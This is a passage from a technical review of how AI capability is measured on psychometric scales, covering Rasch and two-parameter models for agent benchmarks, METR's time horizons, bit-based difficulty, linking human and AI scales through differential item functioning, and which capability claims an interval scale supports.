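Gringras and Salahshoor used the index to measure how far the AI systems tested in 12,668 academic papers were behind the best one available at the time, and found a median gap of 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). The ratio would be the same if Epoch had chosen other values for its two reference systems. But interpreting it as a ratio of capability differences requires a point near 140 to represent as much capability as a point near 150, which a model with free slopes can't guarantee.

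### A Rasch scale for agents

Krsteski and colleagues collected 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks, covering 11,891 tasks, 343 language models and 221 scaffolds. They fitted the Rasch model to the individual tasks, with a standard normal prior for abilities and difficulties. The unit is the logit, and zero is the average ability. For each language model on each benchmark, they kept only the scaffold with the highest success rate. Each ability estimate therefore describes a language model with its best scaffold. This selection favours language models that ran with many scaffolds, since the highest success rate may be partly due to chance.

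They compared their ranking with Epoch's and found a rank correlation of 0.84 for the 74 language models on both lists. The correlation was 0.85 for programming and 0.84 for mathematics. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.84 means that roughly one pair of models in six has a different order on the two scales. Some of these differences must come from the choice of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also ranked the top models differently from Epoch, with Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and suggested the same explanation.

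Krsteski and colleagues also fitted a two-parameter model, which gave almost the same ranking of language models as the Rasch model (rank correlation 0.99). This is reassuring if only the ranking matters, but it does not support the Rasch assumption that all items discriminate equally, because a rank correlation ignores the distances between systems, where the two models differ most.

There are also empirical reasons to doubt that one ability is enough. Krsteski and colleagues fitted separate Rasch models to five groups of benchmarks (programming, research and reasoning, enterprise workflows, graphical interfaces, and function calling). Across 55 language models, one component explained 54.8% of the variance in the five abilities, and three were needed to explain 80%. They filled in missing values with each group's average, which weakens the correlations between groups, so the first component's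 true share may be higher. They also warn against using the estimates for rarely tested language models to rank them globally.

For the scale in each field, task difficulties were fixed at their values from the full data, and abilities were re-estimated from that field's tasks alone. This form of anchoring keeps the abilities on a common scale as long as the tasks' relative difficulties are the same for every system.

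A task's Rasch difficulty also depends on the rule for scoring it. HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work, applies between 23 and 194 checks to each task and counts an attempt as successful only if it passes all of them. Under this rule, 0.17% of attempts succeeded. When Krsteski and colleagues required only half of the checks, 30.28% of the same attempts succeeded. The change is about 5.5 logits, twice GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on the CAISI scale.

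### METR's time horizon

A difference in logits shows how two systems compare, but not what either can do. Some scales therefore tie difficulty to a quantity that people already understand. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) names the Lexile Framework for reading as a precedent. Lexile rates texts by features such as sentence length and word frequency, and places readers on the same scale.

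METR uses the time a software professional takes to complete a task. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Writing t for a task's human time and h for the system's horizon, METR's equation is

logit of success = c(log₂ h − log₂ t).

The logarithm of the horizon serves as ability, and the logarithm of human time serves as difficulty. The difficulties come entirely from people and don't depend on AI results. The data cover 228 tasks and 26 systems. For most tasks, METR averaged the times of people who succeeded, typically from about four attempts per task. For the 29% of tasks without usable measurements, it used an expert's estimate.

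If the slope c were the same for every system, this would be a Rasch model with known difficulties and a different unit. In its main analysis, METR gives each system its own slope, so which of two systems ranks higher can depend on the success rate used. Suppose system A has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.5, while system B has a horizon of 40 minutes and a slope of 1. A is ahead at a success rate of 50%, but at 80% its horizon is 9 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for B.

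METR also tried a common slope for all systems. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted results on held-out tasks better than the original on 11 of 12 measures. With a common slope, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, so the unit has a constant meaning.

Both versions assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that never falls. In a second model, they also let each task's difficulty deviate from the curve and let groups of related tasks be easier or harder than expected. The curve was close to a straight line over most of its length but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

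Both models had better average scores than the common-slope version on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons for these systems lie outside METR's 95% intervals, which evidently don't include uncertainty about whether the line is straight.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that a system's repeated runs on the same task are far from independent. Assuming independence, the common-slope version predicts that about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task will be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. Persistent strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks would produce this pattern. The second model therefore includes a correlation between runs, which reduces the weight of tasks that a system attempted many times.

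The second model also gives each system a Rasch ability in logits. Nguyen and Fithian found that, with the best choice of zero and unit, these abilities matched METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale with an R² of 0.996, a closer match than the second model's own horizons achieved. Equal distances on METR's logarithmic chart therefore represent approximately equal gains in logits. The labels in minutes are less reliable, since a system at "10 minutes" does not necessarily complete half of all ten-minute tasks.

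The good match depends on the flat stretch being short. Human times for the current tasks go up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not rise at the same rate for longer tasks. In other fields, human time may be a poor guide to difficulty. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos.

### Estimating human time from AI results

Liu and colleagues instead estimated difficulties from AI results alone, then converted them into human time. They combined METR's data with four other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and the cybersecurity test Cybench, and fitted a two-parameter model. Where METR's data had repeated runs of a task, they counted the task as a success if at least half of the runs succeeded.

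A regression of the logarithm of human time on difficulty for METR's tasks had an R² of 0.81, and each unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. A system's horizon is the human time the regression predicts for a task whose difficulty equals the system's ability. Converting ability to human time removes the arbitrary unit of the two-parameter model, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties would halve the regression's slope and leave the predicted times unchanged.

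Liu and colleagues argue that if capability grows exponentially over time, ability rises linearly, and difficulty must therefore be linear in the logarithm of human time. The conclusion does not follow, because how fast systems improve from year to year does not determine how difficulty depends on human time. Support for a straight line has to come from the data, and an R² of 0.81 over the whole range is compatible with the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

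The factor of 2.26 also depends on the direction of the regression. Predicting difficulty from the logarithm of human time and inverting the result would give a factor of about 2.7. Over five units of difficulty, the two conversions differ by a factor of 2.6. Krsteski and colleagues repeated the original analysis with 158 tasks and got a factor of 2.23, but their data overlapped with the original data, and they present the result only as a check on their software.

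Predicting times for tasks from other benchmarks is a stronger test of the conversion. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and twice the time of the first human team to solve the task, and the R² was 0.45. The method did better than asking Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 to estimate the times from the task descriptions. However, Liu and colleagues had to exclude the Cybench tasks that no system solved.

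They estimate that the horizon doubles roughly every six months, and they compute a 95% interval for this trend by bootstrapping over the leading systems. They refit the trend line to each resampled set of systems but keep the difficulties and the conversion to human time fixed, so the interval does not include the uncertainty in either.

### A scale in bits

Hernández-Orallo's test, called C-test ONE, sets difficulties without using the results of the systems under test. Each item is a sequence to continue, such as the initials of the chemical elements in order. The difficulty depends on how much help a reference language model needs to find the answer. It has two parts:

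difficulty in bits = cost of the cheapest hint + log₂(number of tokens the reference model processes).

A hint adds −log₂ of the probability that the reference model assigns to its wording after seeing the sequence. If a hint has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the reference model processes 4,096 tokens to reach the answer, the difficulty is log₂ 1,024 + log₂ 4,096 = 10 + 12 = 22 bits. Each additional bit doubles the effort of finding the answer by trying possible hints. Nobody can try every hint, so the published difficulties are upper limits that a better search could lower.

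Hernández-Orallo gave the items to 12 language models and fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. A model's ability is the number of bits at which its curve crosses 50%. Each curve has its own slope, as in METR's main analysis. One logit corresponds to about 44 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 26 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A bit therefore has a definite meaning in terms of search effort, but its effect on the odds of success depends on the model.

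The scale has a natural zero, and Hernández-Orallo describes it as a ratio scale, on which one system could have twice the ability of another. For this to be useful, the ratios should not depend on the choice of reference model. The published curves give these abilities, in bits, with two different reference models:

| System | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 152 |
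| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 98 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's ability relative to Claude Haiku 4.5 is similar with both reference models, at 1.8 times with one and 1.9 times with the other. But changing the reference model moves Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 12% below Claude Haiku 4.5 to 26% above it. Part of that change may be chance, because the two reference models certified small and different sets of items as solvable with a hint, 51 for Qwen3-14B and 38 for Phi-4.

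Difficulty in bits predicted success, with a rank correlation of −0.79 across items and systems when Qwen3-14B was the reference. The abilities correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch index, but only ten of the systems were on both scales, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.94.

The method's main attraction is that, unlike a Rasch analysis, it can assign a difficulty to items no system has solved. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, the hardest item has a difficulty of 380 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls below one third at 190 bits. Few items are in the upper part of this range, and their order will remain a prediction until some system can solve them.

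## How are humans and AI systems placed on one scale, and does it hold for both?

An analyst can say that an AI system is one logit above the average programmer only if both are on one scale. Separate Rasch analyses of people and AI systems each have their own zero, so the analyst has to link them through tasks that both groups attempted. The link holds only if those tasks have the same relative difficulties for both groups, and the evidence so far suggests that they often don't.

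### Linking designs

The most direct design is joint calibration. The analyst puts people and AI systems in one response matrix and estimates abilities and difficulties together, so each item gets a single difficulty. If an item is harder for AI systems than for people, the estimate falls between the two groups' difficulties, closer to the one for the group that provides more information. With 1,000 people and 20 systems, it will usually be very close to the human value. An analyst who uses marginal maximum likelihood should give each group its own ability distribution, because one normal curve rarely describes both a broad human population and a small cluster of systems.

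Another option is to calibrate the items on people alone, hold the difficulties at those values and then score the systems. Sachdeva and Boudol did this when they placed language-model judges on a human scale of hate speech. The systems' answers don't affect the difficulties, so a new generation of systems can't move the scale.

Sometimes people and AI systems took different tests that have only a few items in common. The analyst then calibrates each test separately and compares the two sets of difficulties for the shared items:

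shift = average difficulty on the human scale − average difficulty on the AI scale.

Adding this shift to a system's ability places the system on the human scale. The shift alone is enough under the Rasch model because both scales are in logits, but under a two-parameter model the analyst would also have to convert the unit.

### An example with five shared items

Suppose the two tests share five items, one of which is unusually hard for AI systems:

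| Shared item | Difficulty on the human scale | Difficulty on the AI scale | Human minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the five items imply a shift of 1 logit, but item 3 is 2 logits harder for AI systems than the other four would suggest. Including it lowers the average shift to 0.6 logits. A system at 1.5 on the AI scale is therefore at 2.1 on the human scale if the analyst keeps item 3, and at 2.5 if the analyst drops it. If the average person is at 2.3, the system appears worse than average when item 3 is kept and better than average when it is dropped.

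Keeping the item lowers every AI system's estimate by 0.4 logits, the discrepancy of 2 logits divided by the five shared items. With 50 shared items, one such item would lower the estimates by 0.04 logits. But if a fifth of the items had the same discrepancy, the error would still be 0.4 logits.

The error can be larger when the analyst holds the human difficulties fixed and scores a system on these five items alone. Suppose the other four items correctly place a system at 1.0 on the human scale. It would solve 2.87 of the five items on average, which corresponds to an ability of 0.44 under the human difficulties. The estimate is 0.56 logits too low, rather than 0.4, because item 3 is fairly close to the system's level and so has more than a fifth of the weight.

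The link between the scales also has a standard error. The five differences in the table have a standard deviation of 0.89, so their average has a standard error of 0.89/√5, or 0.40. If the system's ability has a standard error of 0.20 on the AI scale, its combined standard error on the human scale is 0.45. Giving the system more test questions would hardly reduce this combined error. The linking error cancels when comparing two AI systems, but not when comparing a system with a person.

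Dropping item 3 may be a mistake, because the data show only that it is inconsistent with the other four. Perhaps item 3 is the one fair comparison, and the other four are 2 logits easier for AI systems because their answers were in the training data. The shift would then be −1, and the system would be at 0.5 instead of 2.5. Both explanations predict the same answers, so no statistical test can distinguish them. Analysts usually trust the majority of the items, which is risky on a benchmark that has been public for years. Testing the systems on newly written versions of the four items would be more informative.

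### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if members of two groups with the same ability have different chances of solving it. Item 3 shows DIF. A system one logit above a person has 2.72 times the person's odds of success on each of the other four items, but 0.37 times the person's odds on item 3. The order of the system and the person reverses on item 3, so single cancellation fails, and "one logit more capable" is true only for a particular list of items.

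A common scale requires the items to have the same relative difficulties for humans and AI systems. It doesn't matter if every item is 2 logits harder for AI systems, because that is indistinguishable from all the systems being 2 logits less able.

To test an item, the analyst chooses other items as anchors, uses them to calculate the shift, and compares what remains with its standard error:

DIF = difficulty on the AI scale + shift − difficulty on the human scale

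z = DIF / √(SE(AI)² + SE(human)²).

With the other four items as anchors, item 3 has a DIF of 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 logits. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies this kind of test to language models, with languages as the groups. It compares each item's difficulty in another language with its difficulty in English, and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. Because of the anchors, there is no need to assume that the models are equally able in both languages.

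When a DIF test compares humans with AI systems, the small number of systems limits what it can detect. If 20 systems are all at an item's level, the standard error of the item's difficulty for the systems is 0.45 logits, even if data from thousands of people make the human estimate almost exact. A DIF of 2 logits would be easy to detect, but one of 0.5 logits would usually be missed. An 80% chance of detection requires a DIF of about 1.25 logits, so an item that passes the test may still have substantial DIF. If the systems are 2 logits above the item, the standard error rises to 0.69 logits.

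The older Mantel–Haenszel method needs no separate calibrations. It compares the odds of success on an item between people and AI systems with the same total score. The method works only where the two groups' scores overlap, so few test-takers can be compared if most people solve half the items and most systems solve nearly all of them.

Similar problems arise when comparing individuals. According to Sočan (2026), researchers widely regard scalar invariance as essential for comparing the average scores of groups. Scalar invariance means that the items have the same discrimination and the same difficulty in both groups. He considers it less clear when individuals who have the same score but belong to different groups can be compared. In the five-item example, a person who solves three items has an estimated ability of 0.59. A system that solves three has an ability of 1.16 when the calculation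 uses item 3's difficulty for the system.

### Do people and AI systems find the same items hard?

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) apply this method to educational tests in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, so that teachers can adapt the tests to the presence of chatbots. Two of the researchers, Strugatski and Alexandron, had earlier proposed a way to detect AI cheating on multiple-choice tests in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024). Their approach relies on chatbots producing different patterns of answers from people. If the items had the same relative difficulties for a chatbot as for people, and its answers were just as random, the pattern alone could not distinguish it from a person of equal ability.

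Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that human and AI errors are correlated, given a good measure of difficulty. They mention simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, and the relationship between human working time and AI success in METR's data. But a correlation can be high even when many individual items have large differential item functioning (DIF).

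Researchers who want to replace human pilot tests with AI answers have run into this problem. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a case where the order of the items was partly right, but the estimated difficulties had a root-mean-square error of 1.90 even though the human values ranged only from −2 to 2. Assigning the middle value to every item would have given an error of about 1.15 if the items were evenly spread over that range. In another case, ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national test with 1,031 items.

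Only the part of these errors that varies from item to item is differential item functioning (DIF), and only that part is evidence against a common scale. A root-mean-square error combines it with the part that is constant across items, so reports should also give the standard deviation of the errors, which excludes the constant part.

### Who the humans are

Even with identical relative difficulties, the position of "humans" on the scale depends on which people took the test and under what conditions. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collects human scores from the literature, including these:

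| Benchmark | Who took it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | People with or working towards a PhD in the field | 81.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | People with or working towards a PhD in another field | 21.9% |
| MATH, hardest level | One computer science PhD student | 40% |
| MATH, hardest level | One three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 90% |
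| MMLU (general knowledge) | Crowd workers | 34.5% |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenarios) | Majority vote of five crowd workers | 95.6% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | Teams totalling about 40 people, with internet access, in 4.5 hours | 35% |

The two groups of experts on GPQA Diamond are at least 0.6 logits apart. Selection probably explains part of this gap. GPQA's creators chose the Diamond questions largely because experts had answered them correctly and most non-experts had not. This raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts' score, which is below the 25% expected from guessing.

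A group is also a different test-taker from its members. If five people each answered 82% of the HellaSwag questions correctly and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right 95.6% of the time, which is about 1.6 logits above a single member. The 35% for FrontierMath counts every problem that at least one team solved, so every team may have scored lower.

Time limits also affect the comparison. The UK Biobank test of reasoning, which Romero and colleagues use, gives people two minutes for 13 questions, or about nine seconds each. An AI system that takes the test without a limit is doing a different task. Incentives are harder to assess. The crowd workers scored 34.5% on MMLU, not far above guessing, and we can't tell from the score whether they didn't know the answers or didn't try.

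Small human samples add error that does not depend on the items. The human score on SimpleBench, a test of common-sense reasoning, comes from nine people. If abilities in the population have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the average of nine people has a standard error of 0.5 logits, however many questions each person answers. For the single PhD student who took the MATH test, the standard error would be 1.5 logits, and it cannot be estimated from one person's score. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, who found that existing human baselines were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons with AI.

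### Human tiers on Epoch's scale

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used these scores to add people to the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sorted them into tiers and treated each tier as one more test-taker. The values are in the scale's original units, not the index points that put GPT-5 at 150:

| Test-taker | Location |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
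| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

The lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including HellaSwag and ARC-AGI, because people find them easy and AI systems have found them hard. This put the domain expert above the average human. With all 38 benchmarks, the average human ranked higher.

Missing data caused part of this reversal. Crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. Because the difficulty estimates come almost entirely from AI results, the common-sense tests were rated as hard, and crowd workers got too much credit for passing them. When the lab filled in perfect scores for generalists and experts on tests that average humans nearly always pass, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. More human data could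 therefore put the human tiers in a sensible order, but it could not change the fact that different benchmarks are hard for people and for AI systems.

The lab estimated that the best AI systems would reach the top-performer tier in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That interval excludes the uncertainty in the tier's location on the scale. The location is based on two scores of 90%, from two people with different skills. One is the Olympiad medallist, and the other is a top player on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken.

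In a second analysis, at the end of August 2026, the lab estimated four abilities for every test-taker instead of one. It named them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests. The model weights the four abilities differently for each benchmark, so the lab could put ARC-AGI back in the data. This version predicted left-out scores much better than the single-ability version did.

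The data were too sparse to determine the four abilities on their own. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, or about six per test-taker. Repeated fits produced different sets of abilities until the lab added two assumptions. It required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and it expected each new AI release to improve on its predecessor. The human tiers therefore appear in a sensible order partly because the lab assumed they would.

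Even then, four of the ten runs fitted the scores as well as the other six but placed the human tiers differently. On average, they put the tiers 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.71 units higher on fluid intelligence. In the six runs, the best AI systems have probably passed the average human in fluid intelligence, but in the four they have not. An uncertainty interval calculated from either set of runs alone would not reflect this disagreement.

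The result for scientific knowledge is much more stable, since the tiers moved by only 0.04 units. The best systems were above every human tier with probabilities between 0.85 and 0.95. But the lab notes that the benchmarks used to measure this ability reward broad recall more than doing science.

### Rating the demands of a task

The scales above estimate task difficulty from test results, so the estimates depend on who took the tests. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to avoid this by rating the tasks themselves. Each of their 18 rubrics describes levels of demand from 0 to "5 or more", with example tasks for each level. Eleven rubrics cover capabilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual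 a task is and how much work it contains.

A task gets a separate level on every rubric. In the Sally–Anne test, for example, the test-taker must say where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This task may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which gave 289,944 ratings. For each of 15 language models, they then plotted success rates against the demand levels and derived 18 abilities.

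A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. Demand levels predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on text features or fine-tuning did, especially on benchmarks left out of the predictor's training.

Neither the demands nor the abilities depend on which other AI systems are in the study, which is an advantage over Rasch difficulties. But a given level on a shared rubric may not be equally hard for a person and for a system, and human results are needed to check this. For example, ten simple additions in one exercise require the same arithmetic as one, but the extra volume could add far more difficulty for people than for a computer, or the reverse.

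### Anchoring the levels to the world's population

Romero and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, add a human reference to these rubrics. They want each level to correspond to the share p of the world's population that would succeed:

level = −log(p) / log(B).

If the base B is 10, one person in ten can solve a level 1 task and one in 1,000 can solve a level 3 task. Romero and colleagues took human success rates from the school tests PISA and TIMSS, the reasoning tests ICAR and UK Biobank, and ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions designed for AI. None of these samples represents the world population, so the researchers asked language models to estimate the worldwide success rate on each item. They described the test-takers in the prompts and asked the models to consider age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

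To check the estimates, they gave the language models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants or those from one country, and asked for the success rates of the full sample:

| Test | Correlation with the full sample, subgroup's own results | Correlation with the full sample, language models' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | About 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| TIMSS | About 0.83 | About 0.5 to 0.7 |

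On ICAR, the best language model also reduced the average error from 6.8 to 3.0 percentage points. On TIMSS, whose participants come from many countries, the estimates followed the true success rates less closely than the unadjusted results did. TIMSS is closer to the real task, which is to generalize from particular countries to the whole world. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the error grows with cultural distance but expect better language models to reduce it.

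They then compared the estimated success rates with the rubric levels to find the base for each kind of demand. The base was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition and 5.1 for knowledge. Two extra levels of volume would therefore reduce the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 1,000, but two extra levels of knowledge would reduce it only by a factor of 26. A system's raw levels on the two rubrics are therefore in different units. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was about 1, so tasks with higher levels were hardly any harder for people, at least according to the language models' estimates.

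After recalibration, Romero and colleagues find that current AI systems are further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities. They call the resulting scales "ratio scales" and write that equal steps represent equal multiples of the odds of success. But their formula uses probabilities, which change by nearly the same multiple as odds only when success is rare. Going from 1% to 0.1% divides both by about ten, while going from 90% to 9% divides the probability by ten and the odds by 91.

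The steps are also unequal in ability. Suppose ability is normally distributed and everyone whose ability exceeds a task's difficulty solves it. Going from tasks that 10% of people can solve to tasks that 1% can solve then takes 1.04 standard deviations of ability, the next tenfold reduction takes 0.76, and the one after that takes 0.63. A scale of rarity can show how unusual a system's performance would be for a person, but it lacks the equal spacing that the Rasch model provides when it fits.

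### Language models in the role of people

Some studies put language models on human scales for another purpose, to replace human participants. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, by Eunjeong Song and Sehee Hong, scored a language model's answers using question difficulties fixed from human data. Song and Hong calibrated 14 survey questions on the answers of 6,245 Korean adults, who rated from 1 to 4 how well they could do things such as send a file or scan for malware, on a computer and on a mobile device. The language model, gpt-oss-120b, answered as 1,300 invented people, or personas, whose age, education, region and sex matched the population.

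| Results on the human scale | Computer, humans | Computer, personas | Mobile, humans | Mobile, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average location (logits) | 0.31 | 2.72 | 1.21 | 2.07 |
| Standard deviation (logits) | 3.97 | 2.44 | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| Share of lowest answers | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |

The personas' answers show how gpt-oss-120b simulates people describing themselves, so the gap of 2.4 logits on the computer questions does not mean that the model is better with computers than the average Korean. The simulation evidently leaves out people with very low skills. Among people aged 60 or over with at most primary education, 86% gave the lowest answer to every computer question, but no persona in that group did.

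More information about each persona did not solve the problem. Song and Hong told the language model that 25 of the personas had not used the internet in the past month. On the computer questions, these personas chose the lowest answer 17% of the time and the second-lowest 75% of the time. Real people who reported the same chose the lowest answer 78% of the time.

The study also found clear DIF in the malware-scanning item, which was 1.8 logits harder for the personas than for people, relative to the other items, on both the computer and mobile scales. Since each scale has seven items, keeping this one in a common-item link would lower the personas' estimates by only about 0.26 logits, which is too little to account for the gap between the personas and the humans.

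The persona answers were also too predictable. Twelve of the 14 items had an infit between 0.45 and 0.68, where about 1 is normal. When the language model answered for the same persona several times, its answers varied only about a third as much as the human scale implied. Less randomness means steeper curves, so a logit estimated from the personas alone would not be the same unit as a human logit. Cronbach's alpha, the usual check of internal consistency, did not reveal these problems, because it was about 0.94 for the personas and 0.94 to 0.97 for the humans.

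These results concern one language model and one survey, but a broader audit supports them. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 language models with 263 employees of a Lithuanian organisation on three questionnaires. The models' answers were too consistent and varied too little, and neither instructions to avoid bias nor sample answers corrected this. Averaging several models did not add diversity either.

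### Does the same test measure the same ability?

DIF analysis assumes that most items measure the same thing in both groups and looks for the exceptions. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) rejects that assumption. It compares giving an AI system a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. On this view, a language model's high score on an intelligence test is not strong evidence that the model has human-like intelligence.

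The objection applies mainly to the name of the ability. If a set of items had the same relative difficulties for people and AI systems, researchers could still use the scale to compare their odds of success, even if the two groups solved the items differently. Calling the scale "reasoning" or "memory" requires further evidence that the scores reflect that ability in both groups.

The same test can measure different things in people and in AI systems. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire from 20,993 people and 56 language models. Such questionnaires include items where agreement indicates less of the trait, so that the trait can be separated from a general tendency to agree. People differed mainly in the trait and showed little response bias, whereas the language models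 differed mainly in response bias and were all close to the middle of the trait scale. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item. A ranking of the models on this test would mostly reflect how they use the answer scale.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 openly available language models with human data on text versions of 13 psychological experiments. In one, the n-back task, the test-taker says whether the current item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Both people and language models are sometimes misled by lures, which are items that match one at a nearby but wrong position. But the models also made far more false alarms than people on ordinary items that matched nothing. Comparing only the effect of lures would therefore make the two groups seem to behave alike.

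Hou and colleagues also studied which scores are correlated across the language models. Two dimensions accounted for the shared variation, and the first closely followed model size, although larger models were not consistently closer to humans. Groups of tasks that are supposed to involve the same cognitive ability did not predict scores reliably better than random groups of the same size. A language model's average score on such a group is therefore a doubtful measure of the ability the group is named after.

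## Which claims about capability does an interval scale support?

A Rasch scale supports only some claims about capability, even when it fits its data. A numerical claim is meaningful only if it stays true under every allowed change of the scale's zero and unit, because those choices are arbitrary.

### Ten claims about capability

Suppose systems A, B, C and D have abilities of 3, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 logits. On a scale with 400 points for each tenfold change in the odds and 800 points at zero logits, they are at 1321, 974, 887 and 713. The gap between A and B is twice the gap between C and D in either unit. But A's number is 3 times B's in logits and only 1.36 times B's in points, so the scale doesn't support the claim that A is "three times as capable" as B. Percentages have the same problem. If the average person is at 2.0 logits and a system is at 2.6, the system is "30% above human level"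 in logits and 9% above it in points.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A is more able than B | Supported if systems keep the same order on every item | No change of zero or unit alters the order |
| A's odds exceed B's by the same factor on every item | Supported if the Rasch model fits | The factor depends only on the gap between A and B |
| The gap from A to B is twice the gap from C to D | Supported if the scale is additive | The ratio of two gaps is the same in any unit |
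| A has a 73% chance of solving this item | Supported if the Rasch model fits | The chance depends only on ability minus difficulty |
| A is twice as capable as B | Unsupported | The ratio depends on the zero |
| A is 30% above human level | Unsupported | The percentage depends on the zero |
| A is one logit above the average programmer | Needs more evidence | The items must have the same relative difficulties for people and systems |
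| Capability grew twice as fast this year as last year | Needs more evidence | The unit must stay the same as systems improve and tests change |
| A will beat B on other kinds of task | Needs more evidence | The scale covers only tasks like those in the test |
| A will get more work done than B | Needs more evidence | Someone must compare test results with results at work |

The zero of an interval scale is arbitrary, so "capability grows by 40% a year" is meaningless on one. Growth can still be described by comparing differences, as in "each year's gain is 40% larger than the last", because moving the zero doesn't change the differences.

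The same rule limits what an analyst can calculate from an ability. Perrier notes that the tools of quantitative risk analysis require variables with known scale types. Suppose an analyst multiplies each system's ability by its number of users, in millions, to get a risk score. A system with ability 1 and 3 million users scores 3, and one with ability 4 and 1 million users scores 4. If the zero moves so that every ability rises by 2, the scores become 9 and 6, and the first system now has the higher score. A rule that applies to every system above a certain ability does not have this problem, because it uses only the order of the abilities.

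"Twice" has an exact meaning for the odds of success, but twice the odds does not necessarily mean twice the capability. Raising e to the power of a system's ability gives its strength, a term from the Bradley–Terry model. Moving the scale's zero multiplies all strengths by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. A system 0.69 logits above another therefore has twice its strength, which means twice its odds of success on every item.

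### Lewis's case against the current scales

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure shows how large an advance in AI capability is. He divides every such claim into two steps, one from the score to what the test measures and one from that to the capability people care about. If I score 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and you score 4, I am probably better at mathematics, even if the connection at each step is loose. Concluding that I am 50% better would require both connections to be almost exact.

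Lewis objects to the statistical models because the assumed curve (the link function) fixes the size of the intervals. With the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark of equally difficult items is a gain of one logit, and so is going from 73% to 88%. If expected scores instead rose in a straight line with ability, the second gain would be only about two thirds of the first. According to Lewis, an earlier paper on the Epoch index compared these two curves and found almost the same fit, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%.

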